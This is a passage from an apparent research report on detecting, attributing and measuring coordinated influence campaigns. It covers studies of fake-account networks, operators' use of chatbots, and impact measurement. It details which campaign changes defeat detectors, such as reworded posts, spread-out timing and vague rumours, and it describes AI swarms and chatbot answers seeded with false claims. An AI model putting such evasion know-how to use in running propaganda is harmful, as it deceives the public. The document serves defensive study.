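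Pacheco and colleagues mostly kept the strongest 0.5% or 1% of ties between accounts. This is a practical way to find the accounts most worth reading, but it flags some accounts even when none are coordinated. If 100,000 pairs of accounts have anything in common, the top 0.5% is always 500 pairs. For future work, Pacheco and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which software shuffles the items among the accounts many times and counts how often a pair comes out at least as similar as it was in the real data. The shuffling should preserve how much each account posts and how popular each item is. Otherwise, two very active accounts could look coordinated just because they post a lot.

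### When a language model rewords each post

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured how well detectors can still find coordinated accounts when a language model rewords the message for each account. Such tests are usually difficult because nobody knows which real accounts are coordinated, so *TeleTwin* added invented campaigns to a private copy of 1.07 million real messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran in 2025.

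Each campaign had between 5 and 20 invented channels and pushed fictional stories. Every channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. In most versions, it also published four a day that carried the campaign's message. The table shows the AUC of five detectors, each built on a different trace, before and after a change in the campaign's behaviour.

| Trace | Campaign that suits the detector | AUC | Changed campaign | AUC |
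|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Same link | Posts with a shared link | 1.00 | Posts without one | about 0.5 |
| Same two minutes | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Reworded stories about named organisations | 0.86–0.93 | Vague rumours | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One a day, vague rumours | 0.87–0.94 |

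To compare meanings, a model turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then calculates the cosine similarity of the lists, much as in the example with links. The detector identified campaigns that mixed English and Russian as easily as those in one language.

The detector also has to allow for how much each channel publishes, because large news channels inevitably have many posts in common. Antonakaki and Ioannidis divided the number of matching posts by the square root of the two channels' total posts multiplied together:

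strength of tie = matches / √(*n*₁ × *n*₂)

Two news channels with 2,000 posts each and 100 matches have a tie of 0.05, while two campaign channels with 200 posts each and 50 matches have a tie of 0.25. Ranking by the raw number of matches would have put the news channels first.

A detector with an AUC of around 0.9 can still perform poorly against quiet campaigns. When each channel published one campaign post a day in its own voice, the ten channels ranked most suspicious usually included none from the campaign. To catch eight of the campaign's ten channels, the detector would also have flagged 16.6% of the genuine ones, or about 32, so only one flagged channel in five would have belonged to the campaign.

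These errors fell unevenly across political groups. The meaning-based detector wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. In a different test, the detector that looks for similar wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Channels that relay the same news agencies resemble a campaign, and which channels resemble one depends on the week and the method. Anyone who uses such a detector needs to check its errors separately for each political group.

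Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation of Telegram in which one language model wrote the posts for 100 channels, and every detector failed on it. The simulated genuine channels were about 40 times more similar to one another in meaning than real ones are, so a campaign no longer stood out. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, because real users choose among many models and still write much of their own text. But it suggests that meaning-based detection will get harder as more people use AI to write their posts. Some simulated channels also retold a campaign's stories, and the detector flagged several of them as members of the campaign. It may likewise mistake a resident whom Marta has persuaded for one of her accomplices.

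Timing can reveal coordination even when accounts don't post simultaneously. The method in *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media* (Ding, Han and Wang, 2026) tests whether one account's past activity helps to predict another's, so it could find an account that regularly follows another after a delay. The paper reports an F1 of 0.87. An earlier method of the same type had a precision of 80% and a recall of 72% on data about the Internet Research Agency. Rewording posts doesn't affect these timing patterns. However, known operations are a fairly easy test, and two residents who read the same newsletter every morning could also post at predictable times without coordinating.

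### Fans and activists

The three hundred residents who agreed to post the same slogan at eight on Thursday evening would form one of the densest clusters in the stadium data. Fans of the football club that hopes to play there might form another, because they all post the same hashtag within seconds of a goal.

Pacheco and colleagues looked for coordinated accounts in tweets from around the 2018 American midterm elections. The largest cluster on one day contained 404 accounts that had posted through an app called "Backfire Trump", which tweeted at the president whenever someone died from gun violence. These accounts were coordinated and partly automated, and some of the app's claims didn't match independent records, but none of this shows that the account holders lied about who they were. Share buttons on news sites cause a simpler kind of false alarm, because they write the same message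 for everyone who clicks.

*Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) points out that civil society groups may draw attention to an issue at the same time without coordinating. Investigators usually can't verify intent directly, so the paper recommends combining evidence about content, identity, coordination and concealment. It also distinguishes hiding one's name, as a resident who fears an employer might, from pretending to be someone else, such as by posting as "Marta, retired nurse".

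Genuine movements usually leave evidence of how they organised, such as a public appeal, a named organiser or members with years of unrelated local posts. Later posts also help, because residents who agree about the stadium will probably disagree about the next election, whereas a consultancy's accounts may all move together to its next client's subject. If a cluster contains both kinds of account, the investigator should say so instead of describing them all as fake.

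### From a cluster to an operator

A coordination network can show that accounts act together, but not who controls them. The table lists evidence that can help identify the operator, with a reason for caution about each type.

| Evidence | What it can suggest | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hosting | One party controls several sites | Many unrelated sites use the same server |
| Registration dates | Someone created accounts or sites as a batch | A news event can bring a wave of genuine sign-ups |
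| Payments | Who bought the advertisements | The buyer may be a contractor |
| Operators' mistakes | A name, employer or location | Someone may have planted the clue |
| AI companies' logs | Instructions, targets and internal reports | Outsiders can't check them |

Payments often lead to an intermediary. Meta traced the people behind the fake "International Burke Institute" to Russia and reported that they had paid for advertisements in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. The quetzales alone would have been misleading evidence of where the operators were. Meta linked another network, which targeted France and several African countries, to freelancers who were probably working for Russians. It also found that the operators of "Doppelganger", a long-running Russian campaign, had outsourced work to the same contractor as a newer network. A shared contractor is a useful clue, but its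 clients may know nothing of each other.

Operators can also reveal who they are by mistake. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, so three Iranian propaganda operations registered with foreign phone numbers and hid their locations. But they then told Claude where they were, which institutions they worked for and what their jobs were. Their documents carried official footers, and Anthropic confirmed some of the people's roles from public sources. Months of routine office work for the same institution would be difficult to fake, whereas a single remark could be a lie or a joke.

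AI companies can also look for signs of coordination in their own customers' instructions. Anthropic found that some operators reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Outsiders sometimes provide the first lead. The investigation into the Russian operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, and the project's reporting also independently confirmed who was involved.

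### The network of seventy news sites

Anthropic's case against a network of about 70 fake news sites combined most of these types of evidence. On 11 September 2025, sites posing as independent local newsrooms published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The articles differed only in tone, which was adapted to each site's audience.

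This was a good reason to investigate but not proof, because real newspapers often publish the same agency story at the same time. But the journalists named on these sites did not exist. Someone had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, although the sites claimed to serve readers on several continents. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles. Most of those commenting accounts were created in June and July 2025, around the time the sites appeared.

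The strongest link between the sites was that they all ran from a single deployment (one shared installation), whose identifier tied them to one operator's account. This is stronger evidence than a shared hosting company, which two newspapers might use by chance, because whoever controls a deployment controls every site on it. Claude's logs then connected the sites to the production of their articles, which followed a fixed format with exact lengths and three or four internal links. Anthropic traced the operation to a digital advertising agency in France.

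The agency's clients are still unknown. Its sites took different political positions for different audiences, and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants. Of the 8,913 articles that the network published, 318 (less than 4%) were about the Democratic Republic of Congo. These mostly supported its government, and an investigator who had seen only those articles might well have blamed that government. Most of the fake accounts that first followed the network also claimed ties to the country. Anthropic thinks that one or more clients may have had a stake in the conflict there, but it couldn't confirm this and found no evidence that a government was in charge.

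Outsiders can check part of this case because Anthropic published the deployment identifier and a sample of the sites, but they can't verify its account of the prompts.

### Accusations about the data-centre debate

Attribution needs particular care when the accuser has a stake in the subject. In 2026 OpenAI and X each said that Chinese accounts had tried to turn Americans against AI data centres. OpenAI depends on these centres, and X belongs to the same group as xAI, which runs very large ones.

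OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts. One group generated comments and cartoons about data centres pushing up household electricity bills. Fake accounts on X posted them alongside links to real news stories. The other group attacked American tariffs and technology policy.

X's August announcement concerned the farm of 200,000 accounts mentioned earlier, about 200 of which had posted about AI and energy. X called the accounts "suspected Chinese", but TechRadar noted that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China or what the other accounts were doing. The headline of Nitzberg (2026), *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, nevertheless presented X's suspicion as fact.

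| Claim | OpenAI's published evidence | X's published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts were fake | Posts on X that matched text and images from ChatGPT | Screenshots, but no list of accounts |
| The operators were Chinese | Prompts in Simplified Chinese, hidden locations and uploaded work reports | None |
| They worked for the state | A "likely" contractor for provincial governments; the other group's employer is unknown | None |
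| Americans saw the posts | Little or no visible engagement | No figures |

OpenAI's evidence of Chinese origin is fairly strong for the group that wrote about data centres. Prompts in Simplified Chinese could come from many countries, but the work reports also described the team's aims and methods. The evidence is weaker for a set of accounts on X that targeted OpenAI itself. They falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data, and OpenAI linked them to the group that attacked tariffs. None of them appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT. OpenAI based the link on reposts, on accounts from both sets quoting the same tweet within a few hours, and on all the accounts being new with few followers. This is a small coordination network with few traces, so coincidence is hard to rule out.

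Darren Linvill of Clemson University checked X's claim using a collection of data from suspended accounts. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he searched for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement, but X's announcement about the accounts had 3.2 million views.

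Linvill's search covered only one hashtag, so it may have missed some of the 200 accounts X described. The low engagement doesn't show where the accounts came from, but it does weaken any suggestion that their posts caused the opposition to data centres. OpenAI's report lists the same hashtag, so X and OpenAI were probably describing some of the same accounts. If so, the August announcement adds less independent support for the June one than it seems to.

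A claim can be true even if the company making it has an interest in it. OpenAI could have exaggerated the threat, but it admitted that hardly anyone engaged with the posts, which makes its report more credible. X's claim of Chinese origin may also be right, but the public has no evidence to judge it by. Fewer organisations can now check such claims. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) connects X's announcement with the dismantling of American bodies that worked against disinformation, such as the State Department's Global Engagement Center. DiResta also has an interest, having helped run a research project that critics of this work attacked.

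Weak attribution can also harm real people who share the fake accounts' opinion. According to TechRadar, Republicans have called on the FBI to investigate opposition to data centres as a Chinese operation. Both OpenAI and X accept that the debate is legitimate, and residents can object to a data centre without being foreign agents, even if fake accounts agree with them.

### Networks that nobody has found

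Meta says that behaviour-based detection methods "remain effective" against operations that use AI. It found the networks in its August 2026 report through behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis, and it considers these signals difficult for operators to disguise completely. The report includes networks that had tried hard to hide, such as an Iranian one aimed at Azerbaijan that used separate staff and devices for each of its brands. Meta also found about 575,000 accounts in Pakistan that it believes someone was storing for later use. They were mostly dormant, so they posted too little for a text detector to examine.

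This is consistent with the poor results in *TeleTwin*, because Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested what an outsider can learn from public posts, while Meta can also see devices, internet addresses and payments. Meta could link two supposedly unrelated Pages if their operator pays for both with the same card, even if that operator evades every test based on public posts.

Meta counts only the networks it caught, which weakens its argument. Its report would look much the same whether it had caught nearly all the networks on its platforms or one in ten. Meta needed OpenAI's tip to find the "International Burke Institute", which is one reason to doubt that it caught nearly all of them. Antonakaki and Ioannidis similarly object that the lists of removed accounts researchers use to test detectors are biased towards what platforms already know how to find.

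Comparing two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many networks both missed. Suppose a platform finds 40 networks in a year and outside researchers find 20, of which 10 are on both lists. The platform has found half of the researchers' networks. If the searches are independent, it has probably found about half of all networks, which puts the total at about 80. The two lists contain 50 different networks, so about 30 remain undiscovered. The real number is likely higher, because some networks are hard for everyone to find. The method also fails if the two sides share tips, as Meta and OpenAI do.

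A better test starts with a known number of fake accounts. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit happened to be such a test, and the platform's software caught 62% of the team's accounts. But that was one small group run by researchers, not professional propagandists. A platform could get a more useful figure by having staff plant test networks and publishing how many its detectors found. Meta says its present advantage over operators is "likely not indefinite", and repeating these tests would show when it was shrinking.

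## Measuring whether a campaign reached and changed anyone

An investigator can identify a network and its operator without learning whether its posts affected anyone. Public reports usually give the number of accounts and posts because those are easiest to count, but a campaign can post a great deal without reaching many people.

### Output, exposure, engagement, belief and behaviour

| Measure | Data needed | How the figure gets inflated |
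|---|---|---|
| Output: what the accounts posted | Public posts or a platform's archive | Counting copies, filler and posts in languages the target audience can't read |
| Exposure: who saw it | View counts, or the feeds of a sample of users | Bought views; counting everyone who could have seen a post |
| Engagement by real people | Lists of who liked, shared, replied or followed, with checks on those accounts | Accounts in the network that like one another; bought followers |
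| Change of belief | Surveys of the same people before and after, with a comparison group | Treating likes as agreement; ignoring what people already believed |
| Change of behaviour | Records of votes, sign-ups or attendance, with a comparison group | Crediting the campaign with things people would have done anyway |

Output figures can mislead even when they are accurate. The Internet Research Agency posted more than nine million tweets between 2014 and 2017, but *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) notes that more of them were in Russian than in English. View counts are poor evidence of reach if the operator bought the views. At the 2022 prices given earlier, a million fake views would cost about €110.

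Follower counts are easier to check, because an investigator can examine a random sample by hand, as with flagged accounts. If a stadium's Page has 5,000 followers and 120 of a random sample of 200 are fake, probably only about 2,000 of the Page's followers are real.

Engagement figures can also include reactions to posts that the suspected accounts didn't write. *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, from the American think tank CSIS, examines 9,012 posts from the feeds of 19 Bluesky accounts that resembled known Iranian propaganda accounts. Posts that seemed designed to deepen divisions over the war with Iran averaged 150 reposts and 470 likes. But about 42% of the posts in the collection were other people's posts that the 19 accounts had reposted. A popular post by a genuine critic of the war would raise the average even if the suspected accounts brought it no new readers.

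It also helps to count both users and their actions, such as reposts. One of the Bluesky accounts received 5,489 reposts from 3,048 users, while another received 2,268 from only 587. CSIS did not establish that Iran ran any of the accounts.

It can be hard to tell from people's behaviour whether a campaign succeeded without knowing what its operator wanted. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies over an Islamic centre in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people joined the anti-Muslim protest, about 60 joined the counter-protest and nobody was hurt. Nimmo at first assumed that the operation had succeeded, but later doubted it. The turnout was small, and nobody outside the agency knows whether the agency wanted violence.

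### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo designed the Breakout Scale for investigators who can't survey an audience during a campaign. Its grades depend on breakouts, which occur when content is picked up by people outside the community where the operators planted it.

| Category | Definition | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | 15,000 tweets against Polish protesters in 2017, which died out within a couple of hours |
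| Two | One platform with a breakout, or several without | A pro-Chinese spam network on three platforms that got reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakouts on more than one | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before news outlets covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media carry the content | A false Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
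| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets fake |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chair resigned |

If Marta and the sixty bots post in one Facebook group and nobody else repeats their claims, the stadium campaign is in Category One. It moves to Category Two if members share the claims in other Facebook groups, and to Three if the claims also spread between communities on Reddit and X. A report in the local newspaper would put it in Four, and an endorsement by a famous footballer in Five. It would reach Six if the council changed its plans as a result.

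A grade describes a campaign at one moment, so it can later fall as well as rise. It measures only potential impact, because a politician may repeat a message without persuading anyone. Calls for violence go straight into Category Six, however few people see them, because Nimmo wanted the scale to help investigators decide what to deal with first.

Anthropic used the scale to grade its 2026 cases, and two of its grades show how much the grading depends on judgement. It put the Russian operation in the Central African Republic in Category Four because a radio station broadcast the material daily and local news outlets carried it. But according to All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group had created and funded that station in 2017, so the broadcasts were ordinary distribution rather than a breakout. The Category Four grade therefore depends on how independent the other outlets were.

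Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a Three because videos matching its output appeared on several platforms. But Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached a wider audience, and Nimmo's definition of Category Three requires breakouts. A Two therefore seems more accurate, the grade Anthropic gave the Malaysian platform for similar reasons. A Three would be right if some of the unidentified channels belonged to genuine users who had picked up the videos.

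Most of the content in Anthropic's cases drew little or no authentic engagement. The widest authentic reach came through state media, which already had audiences on FM, satellite and shortwave radio and global television. Anthropic stopped several campaigns before they could build a following, so these cases are weaker evidence about campaigns that nobody interrupts.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works best for campaigns meant to go viral. The AI-assisted chats with an Iranian activist's contacts would rank near the bottom, although deceiving a few of those contacts could do more harm than getting thousands of views.

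### What coordinated accounts add to a cascade

A message can spread widely without much help from the fake accounts that posted it. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to estimate what such accounts contribute to a cascade, the chain of reposts that starts from a single post.

One method arranges the cascade as a tree, in which each repost hangs from the account that prompted it. The team counts the ordinary users who reposted directly from a coordinated account. An algorithm then finds the highest count that the same number of accounts could have achieved from any positions in the tree:

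*ρ* = ordinary users reached directly / the most that this number of accounts could have reached

Suppose 200 accounts repost a claim about stadium jobs. Three of them are bots, and six residents repost directly from those bots. If accounts in the three best positions would have reached 60 residents, *ρ* is 6/60, or 0.1. The bots directly prompted only six of the 200 reposts, or 3%, so a *ρ* of 0.1 doesn't mean they caused a tenth of the spread.

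Di Marco and colleagues applied the method to 4,116 Twitter cascades from Britain's 2019 general election. In the larger cascades *ρ* was often about 0.1, so the coordinated accounts used little of their potential. Twitter's data doesn't record whose repost a user saw, so the team inferred this from who followed whom. The team also couldn't tell whether the coordinated accounts were fake.

Full cascades are hard to obtain, so the other method simulates how a message would spread through a network of who reposts whom. The coordinated accounts start with the message, and each account that receives it has one 30% chance of passing it to each neighbour. The team compared the average result of 20 simulations with the result of starting from the same number of accounts in the network's densely connected core.

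In networks that Twitter had linked to state-backed operations, the coordinated accounts often matched or beat the core accounts. Most Iranian campaigns and those from Ecuador and Cuba scored highly, while Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns generally scored lower. The number of fake accounts didn't explain the differences, so their position in the network probably mattered more.

These results show that the accounts were well placed to spread a message, but not that the accounts changed what spread. The number of accounts reached also includes the coordinated accounts, which made up 37% of the network in one campaign from the United Arab Emirates. Neither method can show what people would have reposted if the fake accounts hadn't existed. For example, a resident who repeats Marta's claim might otherwise have heard it from a neighbour an hour later.

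### Field studies of Russia's Twitter accounts

To measure changes in belief, researchers need to connect what people saw with what they thought before and afterwards. Bail and colleagues (2020) did this with 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users in late 2017. Over one month, they found no substantial effect of interacting with Internet Research Agency accounts on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. But the study took place a year after the presidential election, when Twitter had already removed many of the agency's accounts.

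For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues repeatedly surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users and collected the posts that appeared in their feeds during the 2016 election campaign. They could not tell which posts people read, so their figures are for potential exposure.

About 15 people, or 1% of the users, accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian posts, and 10% of users accounted for 98%. The published totals imply that those 15 people each had around 30,000 Russian posts in their feeds over about eight months, while the least exposed 90% of users averaged about ten each. Exposure to news and politicians' posts was less concentrated, with the top 1% of users accounting for 24% of exposure to news posts and 37% of exposure to politicians' posts.

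People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. Most of them probably supported Donald Trump already, which left the agency few votes to gain. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed also contained far more posts from national news media (106 a day) and politicians (35 a day) than Russian posts (about 4 a day).

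Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. How much this rules out depends on the smallest effect that the study could have detected. For a simple comparison of two groups with *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the smallest effect that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting is about:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) standard deviations

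When the 150 most exposed users are compared with the other 1,346, the smallest detectable effect is 0.24 standard deviations, or about 12 percentage points in an evenly split vote. Eady and colleagues could detect smaller effects because they knew people's earlier answers. If those answers explained three-quarters of the variation in later ones, the smallest detectable effect would halve, to 0.12 standard deviations or 6 points.

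Even then, the study would probably have missed an effect as small as the one from the covert chatbot persuasion described earlier (0.034 standard deviations), though it would have been much more likely to detect one as large as the open conversation's (0.36).

An effect that the study missed could have been too small to matter nationally. If a fifth of voters used Twitter and the most exposed tenth of those users shifted by 6 points, about 0.12% of all votes would have changed, which could decide only an exceptionally close race. The study provides little evidence about the 15 most exposed people, because no survey can reliably estimate an effect from so few.

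### Changing the subject of conversation

Comparing people who received propaganda with people who did not can miss its indirect effects. A resident who never sees Marta's posts may still hear her claim from a colleague, in which case both groups have been exposed to it. In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) therefore measured changes in the whole conversation.

Researchers studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories, plants them online and pays influencers to spread them until real users repeat them. Between July 2023 and December 2024, it released 11 false stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. The stories contained unusual words such as "Bugatti" and "Cartier", which hardly anyone had used before in posts about the couple. The researchers could therefore track each story by counting the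 posts that contained its unusual words, without collecting them all.

The table shows the average changes in percentage points, compared with the four weeks before each story appeared.

| Share of posts or searches about Zelenskyy | Before release | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| X posts with the story's keywords | Almost 0% | +7.6 | +0.9 |
| X posts alleging corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 | −0.6 |
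| Google searches with the story's keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 | +2.5 |

The rise in corruption allegations shows that the new stories didn't simply replace older accusations. The rise lasted only a week each time, and the small fall in the second week was indistinguishable from zero. Over the full 78 weeks, the 11 stories raised the share of posts alleging corruption by about a tenth, or roughly one percentage point. Fact-checkers challenged nearly every story, often quickly, but posts alleging corruption outnumbered fact-checks by more than 27 to one.

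The timing and unusual keywords make it likely that the campaign caused the jump in posts mentioning its stories. The corruption figures are less certain, because other news could have prompted allegations in the same weeks, and the language model that classified the posts found only 58% of those that human coders identified as alleging corruption. The keyword counts also include posts that mocked or debunked the stories. Fake accounts may have contributed some posts, but the results were similar or stronger when the team excluded the fifth of users with the fewest followers.

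The study didn't measure belief, and people may search for a story without believing it. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill says that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because politicians may mistake what people discuss for what they believe. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman, linked to one of the campaign's stories, about yachts, while arguing against aid to Ukraine, and Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that JD Vance repeated another. Both stories would fall in Category Five on Nimmo's scale. But Greene might have opposed the aid anyway, so her post doesn't show that the campaign changed policy.

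Storm-1516 provides the clearest evidence that a recent campaign changed a conversation, but it paid for access to real audiences and is not a typical bot campaign. Viginum, a French government agency, examined 77 of the campaign's stories and found that paid influencers did most of the amplification. It did not find widespread use of bots.

### The dispute over cheap content and AI swarms

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that fears about generative AI are overblown. People who want false stories can already find more than they could read, and most other people consume few of them, so cheaper content competes for much the same audience. Someone also still has to get a post in front of readers, however well it is written.

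The field evidence mostly supports this view. In 2016 the Russian posts went largely to a small, partisan group, and most of the content that Anthropic found in 2026 attracted almost no audience. Storm-1516 did better by paying people who already had followers.

The argument about demand is less convincing for comments than for articles, because readers can encounter propaganda in comments without seeking it out. People can avoid a propaganda site, but a resident who opens the local newspaper's story about the stadium may also see the comments underneath. A bot that posts there can reach the newspaper's readers without building its own audience.

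AI chatbots may also give campaigns a new way to reach people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a fake video, linked to Russia, that in October 2026 accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. Operators who can get a story into a chatbot's answers can reach people without having any followers, though one incident doesn't show how often this works.

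In *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues argued that swarms could overcome the limits of earlier campaigns. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that:

- keep persistent identities and memories
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adapt to people's reactions in real time
- need little human supervision
- can work across platforms

Such a swarm could join separate communities, learn how each one talks and make it seem that people everywhere had independently reached the same conclusion. It could also test huge numbers of messages and keep the most successful. Schroeder and colleagues accept that the Russian accounts of 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but they think that campaign shows the limits of human labour.

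This hypothesis is reasonable, but more labour alone would not have solved the agency's problem, because posting ten times as much to the same committed Republicans would have changed few votes. A swarm would have to find people the earlier accounts missed and hold their attention.

DiResta distinguishes between how AI helps produce propaganda and how it influences opinion, and the evidence is much stronger for production. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the research company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI had made campaigns faster and larger. The table shows which claims researchers have tested and which are still forecasts.

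| Premise | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| AI makes content faster and cheaper to produce | Well supported |
| Extra supply finds few extra readers | Fits the field evidence, but untested for comments under popular posts |
| Agents can run a campaign with little supervision | Frenkel and colleagues report crude examples, which outsiders can't check |
| Apparent agreement influences readers | Supported by experiments with human actors and fake ratings, but not by field tests of swarms |
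| Swarms can adapt well enough to reach people whom earlier bots missed | Forecast |
| Fabricated consensus from swarms damages elections or public institutions | Forecast, which Schroeder and colleagues call conditional |

The laboratory trials of chatbots don't settle the dispute because they guaranteed participants' attention, which a real campaign has to win. A more useful experiment would place volunteers on a simulated platform and randomly vary whether fake commenters adapt to the volunteers' replies. Researchers could then measure whether they misjudge majority opinion, change their own views or stop posting.

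Repeating Eady and colleagues' study would test the claim about reach. If swarms work as predicted, the most exposed 1% of users should account for much less than 70% of exposure, and people outside the target party should receive far more of it. The repeat study would need access to users' feeds and a reliable list of the swarm's accounts.

### Distrust and exaggerated success

A campaign that persuades nobody may still make people suspicious of one another. Schroeder and colleagues expect that trust will fall as users realise how much online speech may be machine-written, and that some people will retreat into private groups. They also warn that people could start to discredit real users by falsely accusing them of being bots.

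The size of this harm is uncertain. Researchers could estimate it by showing people the same genuine comments with and without a warning about bots, then comparing the share they wrongly call fake. If the warning raised that share from 10% to 25%, it would cause 15 more false accusations per 100 genuine comments. Researchers would have to weigh any benefit from spotting more bots against those mistakes.

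Some operators may welcome discovery, because news of a hidden network can create as much doubt as its posts did. Even critical coverage can spread a message to new readers, as Nimmo observed when British tabloids quoted a Russian account's anti-Muslim tweet. Warren and colleagues cite a similar warning that fixating on foreign disinformation can lead people to see dissenters as speaking for foreign spies.

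Operators also have reasons to exaggerate their success to clients and superiors, as in the Malaysian and "Dark Clark" cases. Nimmo cites former employees who said the Internet Research Agency tracked its staff's daily posts and comments, as well as likes and retweets. None of these figures shows that a voter changed their mind. Thomas Rid, a disinformation scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told Lawfare that collective fear of influence operations helps explain why so many Russian contractors now work in the field.

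An operator's internal report is therefore better evidence of what the operator tried to do than of what it achieved. An investigator can check a claimed success by finding the posts, removing duplicate and fake accounts from the engagement figures, and looking for the same story in places the operator didn't control. If a report claims a million views but the posts have only a dozen replies, all from accounts in the network, the campaign probably had very little influence.

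## Making fake accounts more expensive and removing them

An operator whose campaign fails can start again the same day if new accounts cost ten cents each. No platform or government can prevent this entirely. Schroeder and colleagues therefore argue that technical defences should make campaigns harder and more expensive to run, and make discovery more likely and more damaging for the operator. A measure's effect depends on which cost it raises, because some of an operator's costs are so small that even a fiftyfold increase hardly matters.

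### Phone numbers and SIM cards

Governments can most easily influence the price of an SMS verification. An operator who wants to keep *N* accounts running for *T* days, when each account survives for *L* days, has to pay:

cost = *N* × (*T*/*L*) × price per verification

Suppose a campaign runs 1,000 accounts for two months and pays the average British or Japanese price given earlier.

| Price per verification | Accounts survive two months | Accounts survive one month |
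|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (United Kingdom) | $100 | $200 |
| $4.93 (Japan) | $4,930 | $9,860 |

Halving how long an account lasts doubles the bill in either country, so SIM rules and removals strengthen each other. Even the highest of these bills would be small for a state, at about 0.4% of what the Internet Research Agency would have spent in two months at its September 2016 rate.

The added cost would matter more to a small firm. The campaign of 100,000 text posts from 1,000 accounts would cost $17,970 instead of $8,210 if staff checked every draft, and almost $9,900 instead of $108 if nobody did. But making accounts more expensive does little to stop a small local campaign. The stadium consultancy needs only 72 accounts, which would cost about $710 at the highest of these rates, less than one of its employees earns in a week.

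Since 24 August 2026, India has capped mobile connections at nine per person in most of the country, and at six in Assam, the rest of the North-East, and Jammu and Kashmir (Kapoor, 2026, *New SIM rules come into effect that blocks excess mobile connections*). If each number could open one account on a platform, an operator would need the identities of at least 112 people to open 1,000 accounts with Indian numbers.

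Britain has instead banned possessing or supplying SIM farms. The ban is part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, and it took effect about six months later. *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (Jackson, 2026) describes SIM farms as devices that can use five or more SIM cards, together or in turn, to send texts or make calls in bulk. People with a good reason to own one are exempt, and the Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) gives guidance on legitimate uses. Suppliers can also avoid liability by making adequate checks, according to a Home Office impact assessment. The maximum penalty in England and Wales is an unlimited fine.

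The ban affects the more reliable part of the market, which uses physical SIM cards, but it doesn't cover equipment abroad. The Stack's *UK moves to ban multi card SIM farms again* reports similar doubts about whether the ban will reduce scam calls, since many seem to come from other countries. The ban may make the most difference on Telegram and WhatsApp, where an account posing as a British resident looks odd with a foreign number.

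The early evidence concerns fraud. Jackson reports that the mobile operator VodafoneThree helped police identify suspected SIM farms, which led to eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details. It will be hard to tell from official figures whether the ban also affects propaganda. The RPC (2025), which reviews the British government's impact assessments, gave a "very weak" rating to the plan for monitoring and evaluating a group of measures that included the ban. Researchers could help fill this gap by using the Cambridge index to compare British prices before and after the ban with prices in similar countries.

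Russia's experience suggests that vendors will adapt. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of verifications with Russian numbers, the University of Cambridge reported. Vendors operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

### Identity checks and proof of personhood

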